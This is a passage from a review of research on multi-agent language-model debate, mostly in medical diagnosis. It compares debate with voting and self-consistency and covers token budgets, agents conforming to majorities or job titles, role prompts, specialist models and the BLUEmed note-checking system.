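| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Debate beat a single agent by three to seven points wherever there was room to improve, a gain similar to those that designers of medical agent teams often report. Voting gained at least as much, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting.

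In the transcripts, discussion changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as it changed right answers to wrong ones, and nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. But generating more independent answers within the same budget corrected about as many mistakes.

Ferreira and colleagues also compared debate with voting in 80 teams that each combined three different models. Debate averaged 88.4%, and voting among the same models averaged 89.4%. On general questions, a team could get the benefit of mixing models by voting alone.

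A technical fault can make debate look worse than it is. Some reasoning models wrote so much that the transcript filled the space the server allowed, leaving no room for a final answer. The scoring program counted these empty replies as wrong. Debate appeared 1.8 points worse than a comparable vote until Ferreira and colleagues corrected the fault, after which the two were equal. Medical teams of reasoning models that pass long case reports to one another could have the same fault.

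Even when nothing overflows, reading can crowd out reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues give each agent a fixed allowance of W tokens. The room left for its own reasoning is roughly

W − q − (n − 1)m

where q is the length of the question, n the number of agents and m the length of one peer's message. Suppose the case takes 600 tokens, each message takes 400, and the allowance is 3,000. An agent that answers alone has 2,400 tokens left for reasoning. In a debate among five, it has 800.

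The researchers compared debate with self-consistency in 980 combinations of model, task, allowance and team size. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the allowance was generous. Large current models accept far longer inputs than even the generous allowance, so the extra reading in debate mainly adds to the cost of running them.

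A single agent can also use the extra budget to check its own work. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a test with small models, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and was no more accurate.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because the many questions that only debate got right were largely offset by those that only voting got right. A system that used debate only where it helps could therefore do better than either method. The paper's program was meant to choose those questions from the results of a three-way vote, but it could identify only questions on which debate was safe, not those on which it would help.

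Larger models might benefit more from discussion. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in Ferreira and colleagues' pool, scored higher with discussion than with a matched vote when its agents had very different personalities, by 87 to 83 on 100 MMLU questions and by 91 to 89 on everyday knowledge. The researchers call this an anecdote, and differences of four and two questions could easily be due to chance.

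### Agreeing too easily and objecting too much

Agents in a debate can abandon a right answer for reasons other than the patient's findings, either because they give in to the group or because one of them has to object.

In the hospital-note study, the cardiologist agent dropped a sound argument to match the majority. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for such behavior in 14,400 runs of six medical team designs on questions with text or images. As the agents worked, a language model checked their messages for ten kinds of failure that the researchers had identified from earlier transcripts.

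In 98.4% of cases, at least one agent repeated its first view instead of going back to the evidence, though this does no harm when the view is right. In 28.8% of cases, an agent's job title counted as a reason to accept its answer. For one pelvic scan, two specialists kept the same answer in the second round, but the agent writing the summary followed a third specialist because its title was radiologist.

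Discussion seemed to make this worse. Summaries relied on job titles 35% of the time in the first round and 69% in the third. But the cases that reach a third round are mostly disputed ones, so harder questions may explain part of the rise. Three medical experts also checked the auditing model on 400 examples and found 48 false alarms and six missed failures, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

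In 5.1% of cases, the team discarded a right answer that a minority of its agents had given. In one such case, a radiologist agent noticed that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but the other two agents read them as normal and the summary used their reading. A plain vote would have made the same mistake. Discussion should do better than voting in such cases, because the minority can explain what the others missed.

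Designers sometimes respond by ordering an agent to disagree. In Almasoud's rare-disease study, a debate with a compulsory critic scored 27.3%, far below the single agent. Smit and colleagues had seen a smaller drop with GPT-3.5 in a debate where an "angel" agent answers the question, a "devil" agent disagrees, and a judge decides. The final answers were less accurate than the angel's first ones. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a later comparison of debate methods, found that ordinary debate usually scored higher than a single agent, but debate with forced opposition sometimes scored lower than a single agent.

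Smit and colleagues then told the agents to agree with each other a given percentage of the time. A language model can't follow such an instruction exactly, but the instruction changes how readily the model agrees. On 376 questions from MedQA, raising the percentage improved the angel-and-devil debate by about 15%. At 90%, this debate went from the worst method on MedQA to the best. The researchers chose the percentage using a subset of the same questions, which gives the debate some advantage.

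By contrast, more disagreement helped on arithmetic puzzles designed so that the obvious answer is wrong. A doctor doesn't know in advance whether a patient's obvious diagnosis is wrong, so no fixed amount of disagreement will suit every case.

Choi and colleagues tried to improve debate by making agents favor the majority's answer. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. With Qwen, these changes raised the average score after five rounds from about 71% to between 75% and 76%, still below the 76.9% from voting without any debate.

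They also tested an ideal debate in which an agent that gave the right answer could never be talked out of it. No hospital could use this method, because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much a debate could gain by never losing a right answer. It averaged 82.9%. That figure is too optimistic, because agents with wrong answers guessed again in every round, and on a multiple-choice question some of those guesses will be right by chance.

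### Job titles, instructions and data

A specialist role can be just a name, such as "you are a cardiologist". It can also come with a procedure to follow, or with information that the other agents don't have.

Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, tested the effect of the role name alone. They gave six models three sets of medical exam questions, with prompts that assigned one of seven roles, including medical student, expert doctor, emergency doctor and surgeon. As controls, they used a prompt without a role and a meaningless one such as "This is a sentence." Differences in accuracy were generally below two percentage points, and most were not statistically significant. On MedQA, GPT-4o got 80.2% right as a medical student and 78.2% as an expert doctor.

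In three of the smaller models, the researchers also found the neurons whose activity changed most when they added each role prompt, then switched those neurons off. Accuracy fell by similar amounts whichever role's neurons they removed. If the model reasoned in a distinct way as a resident, losing the "resident" neurons should have hurt the resident most. In the largest of the three models, accuracy on MedQA fell by 5.1 points for the resident and 6.0 for the medical student.

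These tests don't rule out every benefit of a title. Most of the roles differed in seniority or country rather than specialty, and the researchers did not match specialists to questions in their own field. A nephrologist prompt might still help more with kidney questions.

Roles could also help a team by making its members' mistakes less alike, even if no member becomes more accurate. Choi and colleagues found a hint of this when they gave Qwen agents roles such as doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer. On the professional medicine questions, the average agent was right 78.9% of the time with a role and 78.7% without one. But the accuracy of the team's vote rose from 79.4% without roles to 82.4% with them, and after two rounds of debate it rose from 80.5% to 84.2%. These gains are only eight and ten questions out of 272, so the experiment needs repeating.

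Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Giving the debating models personalities, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered their scores on average. Three nearly identical personalities lowered scores the most, by 4.2 points on MMLU and 7.3 on everyday knowledge, while very different ones lowered them less. The researchers think that playing any part distracts a small model, and that variety then makes up for some of the loss. More capable models lost less. The loss may also be smaller in a medical team, because a cardiologist is a far more sensible role than a Zen master.

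Giving a model an expert's procedure can affect its performance much more than giving it a job title. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on data-science problems with different combinations of a job title, an expert's procedure, and a tool that summarised the data. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on three of the datasets.

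| Prompt | WiFi | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 37.3 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| "Data scientist" | 37.3 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Expert procedure, no role | 67.0 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Expert procedure, "data scientist" | 66.7 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Data summary, no role | 62.0 | 40.8 | 64.6 |

The role title alone had no effect. The procedure raised the scores a great deal, and almost as much without a title as with one. The data summary helped only on the WiFi task, where Orogat and colleagues think the main difficulty was knowing what the data contained. On a fourth dataset, the summary made the results worse.

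In medicine, a procedure could be the full criteria for acute kidney injury. In the hospital-note study, an agent titled nephrologist accepted a colleague's incomplete version of those criteria, and supplying the full criteria might have prevented that. But a procedure does not always help. In the headache study, guideline prompts raised scores only when each agent got one part of the guidelines.

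A specialist that adds new information can be worth having even when the rest of the team is a strong model. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026), the specialists are separate models with different skills, rather than copies of GPT-4o with different titles. One handles electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and the other handles echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). GPT-4o alone had an AUROC of 0.671, and the system with both specialists reached 0.798.

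Liver ultrasound gave a similar result. *SMILE* (2026) scored descriptions by how many words they shared with a reference text. Four general-purpose agents scored 0.30 using four model calls, while a single radiology specialist agent scored 0.44 using one. Shared words are a crude measure of medical accuracy, but on this measure the extra calls did not make up for the lack of a specialist.

*HeartAgent* (2026) tests a system more like the teams in this field, one that diagnoses heart disease from hospital records. Its designers removed one part at a time and measured how often the right diagnosis was among the first three. The complete system scored between 57.5% and 60.0% across three backbone models. Removing either the general examiner agent or the curated medical knowledge caused an average relative decline of 9.5%, or between five and six percentage points. Removing the specialist reviewer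 caused an average relative decline of 4.9%.

The knowledge base therefore contributed as much as the generalist, and both contributed more than the specialist. Removing an agent also removes its instructions and a round of computation, so the test doesn't show how much the agent's title contributed. A better test would change only the title.

### Debate with and without medical sources

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, April 2026) tested debate and medical sources in the same system. The system has to decide whether a clinical note contains an error, which is a different task from diagnosing a patient. The test set has 597 short notes, and medical experts planted an error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, in 311 of them.

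Two expert agents read the note. One receives passages from the Mayo Clinic's website and the other from WebMD, so a poor source is less likely to mislead both. If they disagree about the note or the error, each answers the other's argument. A judge agent, whose prompt doesn't include the note, then decides from their arguments and from passages retrieved from both sites. Finally, fixed rules cancel some alarms, for instance when neither expert has named both a wrong term and its replacement.

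These are the results with GPT-4o and no worked examples. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Errors found, of 311 | Correct notes flagged, of 286 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with Mayo Clinic pages | 181 | 117 | 58.6% |
| One agent with WebMD pages | 193 | 134 | 57.8% |
| Debate without sources | 270 | 226 | 55.3% |
| Complete system | 193 | 75 | 67.7% |

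The agents that debated without sources flagged 496 of the 597 notes as wrong. They found 86.8% of the errors, but mainly because they flagged so many notes. Flagging every note would have given an accuracy of 52.1%, only three points lower than theirs. Two agents looking for mistakes can always find something to criticise, and without a source to consult, neither has a good way to show that a suspicious phrase is correct.

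The complete system raised 151 fewer false alarms and missed 77 more errors. It got 54 more notes right than the better of the single agents with sources, a lead unlikely to be due to chance. Much of this improvement does not show up in F1, where the system scored 66.7%, slightly below the 66.9% for debate alone. Flagging every note would have scored 68.5%.

You and colleagues conclude that debate and retrieval complement each other, but the comparison doesn't fully separate their effects. Debate without sources produced far too many "incorrect" verdicts. The complete system also has the fixed rules, most of which can only change "incorrect" to "correct", so some of the improvement may come from the rules. The researchers did not test the system without them. They also did not test a single agent with neither sources nor debate, so the results don't show whether debate alone was better or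 worse than asking GPT-4o directly.

Accuracy also depended on the model. With GPT-5.2, a newer model, the same system was right about only 59.6% of the notes, eight percentage points lower than with GPT-4o. The system's prompts and rules may suit the older model better.
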